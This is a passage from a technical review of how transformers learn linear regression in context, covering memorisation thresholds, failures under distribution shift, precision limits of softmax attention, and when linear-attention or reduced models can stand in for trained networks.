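$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Suppose training used only lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, with the same noise variance. The prompt contains one example, and ridge regression uses a penalty of 0.25.

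| True slope | Example | Slope from the Bayesian average | Slope from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (used in training) | (1, 3) | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 5 (new) | (1, 5) | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The Bayesian average is nearly perfect for the familiar function after one example. For the new function, more examples would bring ridge regression closer to 5, but the Bayesian average could never exceed 3.

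Raventós and colleagues found that the number of training functions determined which predictor the transformer resembled. Up to about 64 functions, it closely followed the Bayesian average, so it did very well on the training functions and badly on new ones. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression. The Bayesian average also approaches ridge regression as the number of functions grows, because a large enough sample covers the whole distribution, but the transformer came close to ridge regression with far fewer functions.

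The transformer therefore did better than the Bayesian average on new functions but worse on the training functions. This is surprising because the Bayesian average has the lowest possible training loss, and a flexible, well-trained network is usually expected to approach the best predictor for its training data. The transformer can learn new functions because it does not approach that predictor here.

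### The number of tasks at which the network switches

Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training prompts per function to see whether it would eventually memorise the functions. With 1,024 to 16,384 functions, the extra training moved its predictions away from ridge regression, but with 32,768 or more it moved them closer, even on the training functions. For a smaller four-layer model, the switch occurred between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, and training four times as long did not change this range.

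The effect of further training changes at this threshold, but a network trained on fewer functions can still do fairly well on new ones. With 1,024 training functions, the transformer beat the Bayesian average on functions halfway between two training functions, although it did worse than ridge regression. That may be why Garg and colleagues' model succeeded with only 10,000 training functions.

Several other factors affect the threshold:

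- It roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 16,000 functions in eight dimensions to about 65,000 in 32.
- Weight decay, a training penalty on large network weights, lowered it but also made predictions worse.
- Making the small model wider or deeper raised it. Widening the larger model had no effect.

One possible explanation is that the network memorises the functions but stores them imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training function in the Bayesian average with a small normal distribution around it and tuning the width to suit new functions. The transformer still did better than this modified average, so imprecise memorisation alone does not explain its behaviour.

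The algorithm that best approximates a trained transformer's predictions depends on the distribution of the training functions as well as their number. When Raventós and colleagues drew the functions' weights from a Laplace distribution, networks trained on enough functions matched the best predictor for that distribution, which is not ridge regression.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

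Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict which strategy a transformer follows at each point in training. They describe its predictions as a weighted average of two predictors. In regression, the memorising predictor is the Bayesian average over the training functions, and the generalising predictor is ridge regression. The weight on memorising is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

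$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training functions. Each $K$ measures a predictor's complexity as the compressed size of its code and data. The memorising predictor has to store every training function, so $K_{\text{mem}}$ grows with their number, while $K_{\text{gen}}$ stays the same. Wurgaft and colleagues fit the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's predictions.

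Early in training, $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler, generalising predictor gets most of the weight. As training continues, the more complex predictor's advantage in loss accumulates and can outweigh its extra complexity. A network may therefore learn to handle new functions and later lose this ability, a pattern researchers call transient generalisation.

The crossover happens at $\eta = 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would delay the crossover fourfold. Adding training functions also shrinks $\Delta L$, which delays the crossover further. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed in a related task that the delay grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If the two predictors become almost equally accurate, the predicted delay can be so long that the network never memorises in practice.

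The formula fits well with only three adjustable constants. Across the regression experiments, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions, including at training stages and numbers of functions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting. Dropping any of the constants made the fit worse. In one of their tasks, networks with wider MLPs memorised more, and the formula accounted for this with a smaller fitted penalty on complexity.

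Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge several of the account's limits. It considers only two predictors, and they fitted it to prompts that use training functions, so it has not yet been shown to predict errors on new functions. File size is also a rough measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. In three classification experiments, they had to multiply the generalising predictor's code size by five to get a good fit.

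Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only move towards ridge regression, noting that Raventós and colleagues measured only the distance to ridge regression. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments with 256 and 512 functions, the networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one. They infer that such networks would probably memorise eventually. This does not settle the dispute, because they used far fewer functions than the 32,768 at which Raventós and colleagues saw extra training help, and the networks and noise levels also differed.

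### Different circuits for memorising and generalising

A weighted average of two predictors describes a network's outputs but reveals little about its internal steps. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for those steps in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using two-layer transformers trained on a simpler kind of sequence. Each sequence came from a ten-state Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Training used a fixed set of $K$ chains.

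A network can generalise by counting which states followed the current state earlier in the prompt. It can memorise by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and using that chain's stored probabilities. To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed.

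The generalising networks used an induction head, a circuit that researchers had already found in language models. Its first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each state. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that came next.

In the memorising networks, the first layer also records pairs of neighbouring states, but the second layer averages information about all the pairs into a single "task vector". The final MLP combines this vector with the current state to make a prediction. Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from one chain's sequence into the network while it processed a sequence from another chain, and the network then predicted with the first chain's probabilities. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the vector changed the output.

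They found two thresholds in the number of training chains, with different causes:

| Number of chains | Behaviour during training | What sets the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises without forming an induction head | How quickly each circuit develops |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The network generalises first and memorises later | How many chains the network can store and retrieve |
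| Above about 7,000 | The network keeps generalising | None |

Near the lower threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with one circuit or the other. Slowing the development of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, as expected if the two circuits compete to develop first. The upper threshold is less certain, because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long networks trained on fewer chains took to start memorising. If it holds, some networks would never memorise however long they trained, which would support Raventós and colleagues' view for this task.

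However, two quite different circuits can produce nearly the same predictions, even on new chains. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that could form a task vector but not an induction head. The model came close to the best generalising predictor when it was trained on enough chains and its task vector had at least about 100 numbers (one for each pair of states). These experiments did not include regression, so they do not identify the circuit a transformer uses when it matches ridge regression.

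## Does the match with known algorithms survive unfamiliar data?

The match survives only in part. A standard transformer that matches OLS on familiar prompts stays fairly close to it when the labels become noisy or the query comes from an unusual region. It departs sharply from OLS when the inputs or functions become much larger, or when the inputs point in directions missing from training. These failures might mean that the network never ran a regression algorithm, or only that it runs a limited version of one.

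### The first shift tests

In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested their 12-layer transformer on altered 20-dimensional prompts without retraining it. When they confined the inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error after 40 examples was 0.00057, about the same as the 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. The error rose to 0.004 when each coordinate kept one sign across all the examples but the query's signs were random.

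When the labels are noisy, the error of OLS jumps if the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, because the fit then follows the noise too closely. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty avoids the jump. The transformer, which had only seen exact labels in training, showed a jump similar to that of OLS. This shared weakness is better evidence that the transformer resembles OLS than a shared success would be, because two methods can easily both succeed without being alike.

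The network did worse on inputs with very uneven variances, from about 12.5 in one direction to 0.03 in another. It matched OLS for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling. Fu and colleagues' transformers could handle badly scaled inputs after training on them, so the plateau probably comes from the training data rather than a limit of the architecture.

*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) suggests that Garg and colleagues' test succeeded because the shift was within the prompt, between the examples and the query. In the test with fixed signs, for instance, each input on its own looks like a training input, and only the combination is unusual. Most of the shifts were also mild. Except in the scaling tests, Garg and colleagues kept the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training.

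The scaling tests were harsher. The table shows the error after 40 examples.

| Scale factor | Function's weights scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

When Garg and colleagues tripled the weights, the transformer's squared error rose 46-fold. The error of OLS, ridge regression with a fixed penalty or GD from zero should rise at most ninefold, so the transformer does not exactly match any of them. The paper still describes the network as relatively robust to scaling the weights, and less robust to scaling the inputs.

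### A limit on precision

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard from numerical analysis in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. By this standard, a good least squares solver works on a broad range of problems and keeps improving its answer until rounding stops it. They used 32-bit numbers, for which rounding limits the mean squared error to about $10^{-14}$.

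They trained transformers with up to 64 layers to output the weight vector for 20 noise-free examples in five dimensions. At first, extra layers reduced the error faster than extra GD steps would, as Fu and colleagues had also found, but the gains then faded. Networks with 32 and 64 layers had nearly the same error. The deepest ones reached about $10^{-8}$, while GD continued to an error almost a million times lower.

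An error of $10^{-8}$ is negligible for most purposes. The small gain from doubling the depth from 32 to 64 layers matters more, because a network that ran one more step of an algorithm in each extra layer should have kept improving.

Liu and colleagues then tested a 12-layer transformer on larger targets. They fixed the largest and smallest singular values of the input matrix, so that GD with one fixed learning rate would converge on every prompt. Making the targets ten times larger raised the transformer's error by a factor of about $10^8$. It would raise the error of GD with a fixed number of steps from zero by a factor of 100.

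The factor is so large partly because the original error is so small. An error of $10^{-7}$, for example, would rise to 10, while always answering zero would give an error of 100. The network would still be using some information from the prompt, but it would be far less accurate than a regression algorithm.

### Why softmax attention cannot multiply exactly

To find the source of the imprecision, Liu and colleagues broke GD and Newton's method into copying between tokens, taking linear combinations, and multiplying numbers. They trained small transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough to copy and to take linear combinations with an error of about $10^{-8}$, but multiplication still had an error of about $10^{-6}$ with eight layers. Larger attention dimensions, more heads and wider MLPs helped little.

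They also proved that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot exactly square every possible input. Since squaring is a special case of multiplication, the layer cannot multiply exactly either.

Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the values, and each value depends linearly on a token. If every number in the prompt doubles, the largest possible output also doubles, but the square of each number quadruples. Attention with fixed parameters must therefore fail to compute the squares of large enough numbers. Adding GPT-2's MLPs does not remove this limit, because their output also grows at most in proportion to their input when the input is large.

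The theorem rules out an exact gradient descent step that works at every scale, like the one von Oswald and colleagues built from linear attention. It still allows a transformer to multiply accurately over a limited range, as Akyürek and colleagues' construction does.

### Polynomial models trained on gradient descent steps

If multiplication is the problem, a network with multiplication built in should do better. Liu and colleagues tested this with linear attention and with BaseConv, a layer that mixes tokens by convolution and then multiplies the result by another linear function of the input. Both compute polynomials. Stacks of up to 100 BaseConv layers with hand-set weights carried out GD with an error of about $10^{-13}$.

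Training did not produce these weights. When Liu and colleagues trained BaseConv on complete least squares problems, it did as poorly as the standard transformer. Softmax alone therefore cannot explain the transformer's limited precision, since BaseConv can represent GD almost perfectly and was also imprecise after training.

Liu and colleagues then made the task easier by training the network to output only the gradient at a current estimate of the weights, given that estimate and the examples. Training still stalled at first, because random variation between batches of training problems obscured the very small corrections that remained. They smoothed the updates over time and adjusted the learning rate according to how similar the gradients from different batches were. With these changes, three-layer versions of both models reached an error of about $10^{-13}$.

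To solve a whole problem, they placed the trained network inside an ordinary gradient descent loop and used its output in place of the true gradient. The error then fell to about $10^{-12}$, far below that of the best transformer. They also trained a single network to take up to four steps at once, with an error of $10^{-10}$. Adding layer normalisation made models of this kind more than 1,000 times less precise.

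On larger targets, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems was 10,000 times smaller for BaseConv than for the transformer. Linear attention was almost perfect on familiar problems, but its error on unfamiliar ones was nearly as high as the transformer's, and its estimates eventually diverged. This happened even though linear attention can represent a GD step exactly and Liu and colleagues trained it only on GD steps, so neither the architecture nor the training guaranteed that the learned step would work on unfamiliar problems.

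### Larger functions and bounded outputs

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 transformers, with 1 to 18 layers, on straight lines $f(x) = ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the tests, they raised the standard deviation $\sigma$ of $a$ and $b$ but kept the input distribution the same. The table shows mean squared errors, leaving out the first two predictions in each prompt because two points are needed to determine a line.

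| $\sigma$ of the test functions | 1 layer, 1 head | 12 layers | 18 layers | Average of 3 nearest neighbours | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.09 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 153.2 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 4.01 | 199.3 |

The labels contain no noise, so OLS would make no error in any row. The 12-layer transformer's error at $\sigma = 10$ was 73.5. If its predictions had scaled with the labels, that error would have been 100 times its error at $\sigma = 1$, or less than 5. Even the crude method of averaging the labels of the three nearest examples did far better at $\sigma = 10$, because its predictions grow with the labels.

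Deeper networks helped but did not solve the problem. Plots of individual predictions showed that every model's outputs stayed within limits, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. They then trained networks on slopes, intercepts and inputs between −5 and 5, so the largest possible label was $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$. Given the function $9x$, their largest network followed the line fairly well while the correct answer was between −30 and 30. Beyond that range, its answers stayed near 30 or −30. For functions much further outside the training range, such as $40x + 40$, the predictions became erratic.

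Training on a wider range of functions moved the boundaries outwards but reduced precision. In one comparison on the same test inputs, a six-layer network trained on the range from −5 to 5 had an error of 15 at $\sigma = 10$, while one trained on the standard normal distribution had an error of 50. At $\sigma = 1$, the network with the wider training had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.00 for the other. Naim and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between precision and generality.

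They conclude that transformers do not use linear regression at all. The experiment with $9x$ seems to us to count partly against this. No training function had a slope above 5, yet the network handled a slope of 9 as long as the answers stayed within its output range. It must have combined the examples in some way that works for new slopes, so the limit on its outputs explains more of this failure than the lack of a general method does.

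### Inputs in unfamiliar directions

The networks can also fail when the inputs are no larger than usual. Hill and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on the standard 20-dimensional task but confined all the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the networks on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 directions perpendicular to it, and from the whole space.

OLS works equally well in all three cases once there are enough examples. The transformer did well in the training subspace and badly in the other two cases. When Hill and colleagues gradually moved the inputs from the familiar directions to the others, the transformer's error also increased gradually.

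The network's behaviour can't be explained by it running OLS on the familiar part of each input and ignoring the rest. When Hill and colleagues removed the unfamiliar part of the inputs and ran OLS on what remained, the errors did not match the transformer's.

However, part of the problem could arise before any regression begins, when the network multiplies each input by a trained matrix. If the training inputs stay in one subspace, the loss barely depends on how this matrix maps the other directions, so training does little to correct it there. Later layers could then receive unusable inputs even if they contain a good regression routine.

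Hill and colleagues also ran a version that avoids this difficulty, in which the inputs covered all 20 dimensions but the weight vectors of the training functions were confined to a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were nearly identical, and the same weakness appeared with subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions. The weight vectors implied by the network's predictions were on average about nine times as long inside the training subspace as outside it.

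In this version, though, OLS is not the best predictor for the training data. A predictor that uses the restriction needs only 10 examples to determine the function, but it necessarily fails on functions outside the subspace. The single linear layer in Kwon and colleagues' theory also fails this way. The experiment therefore shows that the transformer learned an assumption about the functions that plain OLS does not make, but it does not show that the transformer combines this assumption with the examples in an unusual way.

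Hill and colleagues also looked for a sign of the failure in the network's activations. For each prompt, they collected the input tokens' vectors just before the final readout and found the directions along which these vectors were largest. The top two directions were almost the same for all familiar prompts, but changed from prompt to prompt when the inputs came from the perpendicular subspace.

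To measure this, they used some familiar prompts to define a region that should contain 95% of such prompts. The region contained 94% of the other familiar prompts but only 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a transformer trained on inputs from the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the difference depends on the training data rather than the prompts themselves.

Prompts that matched the usual directions more closely also tended to have lower errors. This correlation pools familiar and perpendicular prompts, two groups that differ greatly in error. It therefore supports using the pattern to detect unfamiliar prompts, but is weaker evidence that the pattern can predict which of two familiar prompts will have the larger error.

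### Do the same altered examples mislead different models?

If two models run the same algorithm, the same misleading prompt should mislead both in the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to compare algorithms. The researchers altered a few examples in a prompt so that one model would give a chosen wrong answer, then gave the same prompt to another model. The important measure is how close the second model comes to the chosen answer, not how much its accuracy falls, since a badly altered prompt may reduce any model's accuracy.

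Prompts designed to make one step of GD predict a chosen value also made trained single-layer linear transformers predict almost exactly that value, which fits the earlier evidence that such layers learn one GD step. The same prompts made GPT-2-style transformers less accurate but did not move their answers to the chosen value, regardless of the number of layers. This rules out a single GD step for these networks, as their accuracy on ordinary prompts had already done.

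When prompts were altered to produce a chosen wrong answer, the predictions of the transformers and OLS differed more the further that answer was from the correct one. The difference was considerably larger on prompts altered to mislead a transformer than on prompts altered to mislead OLS. On prompts altered to mislead OLS, some transformers' predictions stayed similar to those of OLS. This suggests that some transformers share weaknesses with OLS and also have weaknesses that OLS lacks.

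Anwar and colleagues also compared transformers that differed only in their random seed. Altered prompts transferred well between three-layer networks and between six-layer networks, but progressively less well between larger ones, even though the larger networks did equally well on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds.

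The paper acknowledges that the networks might instead run the same algorithm with different parameters. Two close approximations of ordinary least squares can make small errors in different places, so prompts designed to exploit one network's errors may have little effect on the other. Poor transfer of these prompts therefore shows that the networks behave differently on unusual prompts, but not how much their internal steps differ. It also means that results from a single large network may not hold for another trained in the same way.

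### When varied training helps

Some kinds of variety in the training data let a transformer generalize well beyond that data. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied functions whose weight vectors had length 1 in ten dimensions. Training used only vectors within a certain angle of one fixed direction, a region that forms a cap on the sphere of possible functions. A cap of 180 degrees is the whole sphere. The tests covered functions at every angle from the centre of the cap.

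Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees were accurate mainly on functions inside the cap, while those trained on larger caps were about equally accurate over the whole sphere. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135 degrees. The number of training functions also mattered, much as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. Networks trained on too few functions did not generalize to new ones, even inside the cap.

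In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the training functions covered most of the task space. The functions outside the cap were still new, because the furthest were 60 degrees from any training function. On functions outside the cap, the transformers did better than a Bayesian average over the training functions, which gives those functions no weight. Networks trained on a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, also had some success outside it.

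Goddard and colleagues compared the more general networks with OLS. The errors were similar at most prompt lengths, but the transformers' error did not fall exactly to zero after ten noise-free examples. Training on caps of at least 45 degrees also let the networks handle weight vectors shorter than 1. This is compatible with the failures on longer vectors, because shorter ones keep the labels within the range seen in training.

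The result does not necessarily conflict with the failures Hill and colleagues found, because a cap contains functions that vary at least a little in every direction, while a subspace leaves some directions out completely. Hill and colleagues also trained a transformer on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size and tested it at scales from 0.5 to 10. Its errors outside the training range were substantially lower than those of a network trained at a single scale. A standard transformer can therefore benefit from varied inputs, which Zhang and colleagues' single linear layer could not do.

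*Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study of robust training, extended this to skewed inputs, inputs that depended on earlier ones, noise with extreme outliers, and functions whose weights were drawn from several distributions. The transformers matched or outperformed OLS, ridge regression and a method that minimises absolute errors. When the weights were always positive, for example, the transformer was clearly better on prompts with up to about 30 examples.

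Cao and colleagues interpret this as the transformer inferring the distribution of the weights from the prompt. It could instead have learned the distribution during training. Positive weights have a mean above zero, so a network that has learned their typical size has an advantage over ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero. Cao and colleagues state that they trained and tested each model on the same distribution in the experiments with unusual inputs. Those results show that transformers can learn good predictors for many distributions, but are not evidence that a network trained on one distribution will handle another.

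### Could the network be running a limited version of a known algorithm?

A possible reply to all these failures is that every real implementation of an algorithm has limits. For example, a pocket calculator can add, even though it fails on numbers too long for its display.

The reply is strong for very large functions. A GPT-2-style network applies layer normalisation just before its final linear readout, which limits the length of the vectors at that point. The network's output therefore has a maximum size, whatever the earlier layers compute. Training may determine the maximum, but some functions will always be too large, so failure on them is weak evidence about the algorithm the network uses on smaller ones.

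Two other results favour the reply. Garg and colleagues' transformer shared the jump in error that OLS shows on noisy labels. Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on noisy labels and tested it on exact ones. It performed much like ridge regression, although OLS does better on exact labels. Both networks kept behaving like the algorithm that suited their training data after the noise level changed.

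A maximum output cannot explain the results for small inputs, because small inputs also lead to small labels. Garg and colleagues' network had an error of 0.30 when the inputs were a third of their usual size. Exact OLS would have no difficulty with such inputs, but an iterative method with a fixed number of steps and fixed settings would, because shrinking the inputs to a third reduces the curvature ninefold. In the earlier example with ten GD steps and a learning rate of 0.5, this would leave about 56% of the error instead of 0.1%. The failure is therefore compatible with a fixed number of steps of GD or Newton's method, but does not single out either.

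The reply is weaker in other cases. A regression method with capped outputs would return its maximum whenever the correct answer was very large, but Naim and colleagues' networks became erratic far outside their range. OLS restricted to familiar directions did not reproduce the errors that Hill and colleagues measured. If large networks trained from different seeds respond differently to the same altered prompts, no single limited algorithm can describe them all there.

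The reply could also become impossible to refute, because any network that is accurate on its training distribution approximates OLS in some sense, and researchers can always describe a new failure as another limit. They can make the claim testable by specifying in advance limits such as a maximum output and a fixed number of steps, fitting them on familiar prompts, and comparing the resulting predictions with the network's on unfamiliar ones.

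## When can a simplified model stand in for the real network?

A simplified model can be reliable for one purpose and misleading for another. Researchers use such models to explain how training proceeds and to predict a trained network's outputs, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Linear attention reproduces several peculiarities of transformer training, but it is less reliable for predicting a trained softmax network's outputs. A reduced copy of a trained network can match the original almost perfectly on familiar data and still give a wrong estimate of how well the original generalises.

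### Training behaviour

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a random batch of data at each step, trains transformers poorly. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, works much better. For many other networks, such as those that classify images, the difference is small. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) looked for the large gap between SGD and Adam in a much simpler model. They trained three layers of linear attention on five-dimensional regression and compared the results with published measurements from full transformers.

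| Feature of transformer training | Three-layer linear model |
|---|---|
| Adam lowers the loss faster than SGD | Yes, to varying degrees, in all three data settings |
| Gradients from random batches contain occasional very large errors | Yes |
| Curvature is more uneven where SGD leads than where Adam leads | Yes |
| The loss curves less along Adam's steps than along SGD's | Yes |
| Curvature grows with the size of the gradient | To some extent |

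The linear models match the full transformers' numbers only roughly. One measure of uneven curvature is the largest eigenvalue divided by the median one. This ratio was 1.4 to 3.5 times as high under SGD as under Adam in the full transformers, and 1.6 to 9.6 times as high in the linear models, where the largest values varied a lot between runs.

A small model makes controlled experiments easy. Some researchers had suggested that Adam's advantage comes from occasional large errors in batch gradients. Ahn and colleagues made these errors more extreme by giving the inputs a distribution with heavier tails but the same variance. Both optimisers slowed down, but Adam's relative advantage hardly changed, so the errors are probably not the main cause. Earlier experiments on full transformers support this conclusion, because Adam kept its advantage even when every step used all the data. Adding layers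 to the linear model did increase Adam's advantage.

The evidence is a list of similarities between the two kinds of network, which could have different causes in each. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their findings lack a solid theoretical foundation and that regression may not capture important features of language data. Their linear model also learned the regression task much faster than a softmax model of the same depth. The linear model may help explain why Adam beats SGD, but it doesn't predict how quickly a softmax network's loss will fall.

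### When softmax attention becomes linear

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) gives a more direct reason for studying linear attention. On very long prompts whose tokens follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a softmax layer computes the same function as a linear one.

The one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the tokens $z$ have mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the query gives each token a score of $tz$. On an infinitely long prompt, softmax attention returns

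$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,e^{tz}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{tz}]} = s^2 t.$$

The exponential weights in softmax attention shift the normal distribution by $s^2t$ without changing its shape, so the mean shifts by the same amount. Linear attention, averaged over the tokens, returns the same value, $\mathbb{E}[z \cdot tz] = s^2t$. In a regression prompt with normal inputs and no shared offset, each pair $(x, y)$ follows a centred normal distribution once $w$ is fixed, so the softmax layer can carry out the same preconditioned GD step as the linear one.

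Both conditions on the tokens matter. If their mean is $m$ instead of zero, softmax attention returns $m + s^2t$ and linear attention returns $(m^2+s^2)t$. If the tokens are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, softmax attention returns $\tanh(t)$, which never exceeds 1, while linear attention still returns $t$. At $t = 3$, the outputs are 0.995 and 3. A change in the shape of the input distribution can therefore make the outputs differ even when the prompt is infinitely long.

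For a prompt of $L$ tokens, Boursier and Boyer prove that the average squared difference between the softmax layer and its infinite-prompt limit is at most

$$c_1\sigma^6\,\frac{\ln L}{L^{c_2/\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $\sigma \ge 1$ bounds the spread of the tokens, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the attention weights. The exponent shrinks as the attention weights grow. The detailed bound has a term that falls as $L^{-1/(192\sigma^2\|U\|^2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\|U\|$ is the largest singular value of $W_K^\top W_Q$. If $\sigma$ and $\|U\|$ are both 1, halving this term takes about $2^{192}$ times as many tokens. This is a worst-case bound, and in the paper's experiments the gap between the two layers narrowed at ordinary prompt lengths.

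Large scores slow convergence because softmax attention returns a weighted average, which cannot exceed the largest token. With $s = 1$ and $t = 3$, the output approaches 3 as tokens are added, but the largest of 40 standard normal tokens is typically about 2.2, and the largest of 1,000 is only about 3.2. In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) proved that in the extreme case, where attention selects only the best-matching token, the error for normal data shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. At that rate, halving the error reached with 100 tokens would take 100 million tokens.

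Bohbot and colleagues also measured convergence on long texts in the language models BERT and BigBird, and found it slower than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate typical of statistical averages. When they let each query in BigBird attend to only a random sample of the tokens, sampling a quarter of the tokens recovered most of the accuracy on a classification task, and doubling the sample added little. Attention over text also has an infinite-token limit, but text tokens are not normally distributed, so the limit need not be linear and these measurements don't show that attention in language models becomes linear.

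Boursier and Boyer extend their result to training. If a softmax layer and its infinite-prompt counterpart start from the same weights, long enough training prompts keep the softmax layer's final loss from exceeding its counterpart's by more than a chosen margin, however small. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof for linear attention therefore also applies to softmax attention when the inputs are normally distributed with any invertible covariance. The extension still requires the special starting weights used by Zhang and colleagues, and it does not specify how long the prompts must be.

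In experiments with five-dimensional inputs and ordinary random starting weights, linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length, but the gap narrowed as prompts grew. Training was less stable with linear attention and occasionally failed and had to be restarted from a different seed. The infinite-prompt theory does not capture this difference.

Boursier and Boyer do not study distribution shift, but their argument suggests that the linear approximation is likely to be worst on prompts with unusually large inputs. Doubling the inputs doubles both the query and the tokens it is compared with, so the scores quadruple, and larger scores slow convergence. In the earlier example with doubled inputs, the softmax layer's prediction was too small and the linear layer's was far too large.

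### A direct comparison on classification

*In-context classification*, a study from October 2026 by Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, tests how well a theory of linear attention predicts the outputs of trained networks on familiar data. Each prompt has a hidden direction $w$ of length 1, and an input $x$ gets the label 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta w^\top x}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the labels follow the direction more consistently. The network outputs the log-odds that the query's label is 1.

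The theory predicts the full distribution of these log-odds when the dimension $d$ is large, the prompt length is proportional to $d$, and the number of training prompts $n$ is proportional to $d^2$. The predicted log-odds are the true ones multiplied by a constant, plus noise. Some of the noise comes from having few examples in the prompt, and the rest from having few training prompts, which leaves the trained weights uneven across directions.

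Rysmakhanov and colleagues derived these results for a model with most of the weights removed. They then trained linear attention with full query, key and value matrices, and its outputs followed the predicted distribution closely. The most extreme outputs deviated slightly from the prediction when prompts were short and there were few training prompts.

The theory described softmax attention only qualitatively. Longer prompts brought the softmax layer's log-odds closer to the true ones, but in all four settings tested they varied less than both the true log-odds and those of the linear theory. More training prompts reduced this variation further instead of consistently improving the match. The comparison of cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities, even changed direction with the ratio $\tau = n/d^2$:

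| $\tau$ | Training prompts ($d = 32$) | Lower cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,120 | Trained softmax attention |
| 20 | 20,480 | Linear-attention theory |

The linear theory overestimates the softmax layer's loss in one case and underestimates it in the other. The softmax architecture may not be the only reason, because the softmax experiment also used $\beta = 4$ and stopped training early, whereas the close match for linear attention was at $\beta = 1$ with a different form of regularisation. Rysmakhanov and colleagues present the linear curve as a reference, not as a prediction for softmax attention.

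A simplified model with linear attention can still help predict how transformers perform on unfamiliar tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, used such a model to derive a measure of how well the training tasks prepare a model for the test tasks. This measure also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers. A simplified model may therefore identify which task shifts are hardest even if it gets individual outputs wrong.

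### Reduced copies of a trained network

Researchers can also build a surrogate by simplifying one part of the trained network and leaving the rest unchanged. Friedman and colleagues did this with two-layer transformers trained on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to predict the type of the next closing bracket. The first layer appears to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

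They simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- Compression kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- Clustering replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- One-hot attention gave all the weight to the highest-scoring token.

The directions and clusters came from 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needed no data. They then compared each copy with the original network.

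| Test sequences | Compressed or clustered copy | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, new choice of brackets | Close match | Close match |
| New structures | Generalises worse than the original | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | Generalises worse than the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

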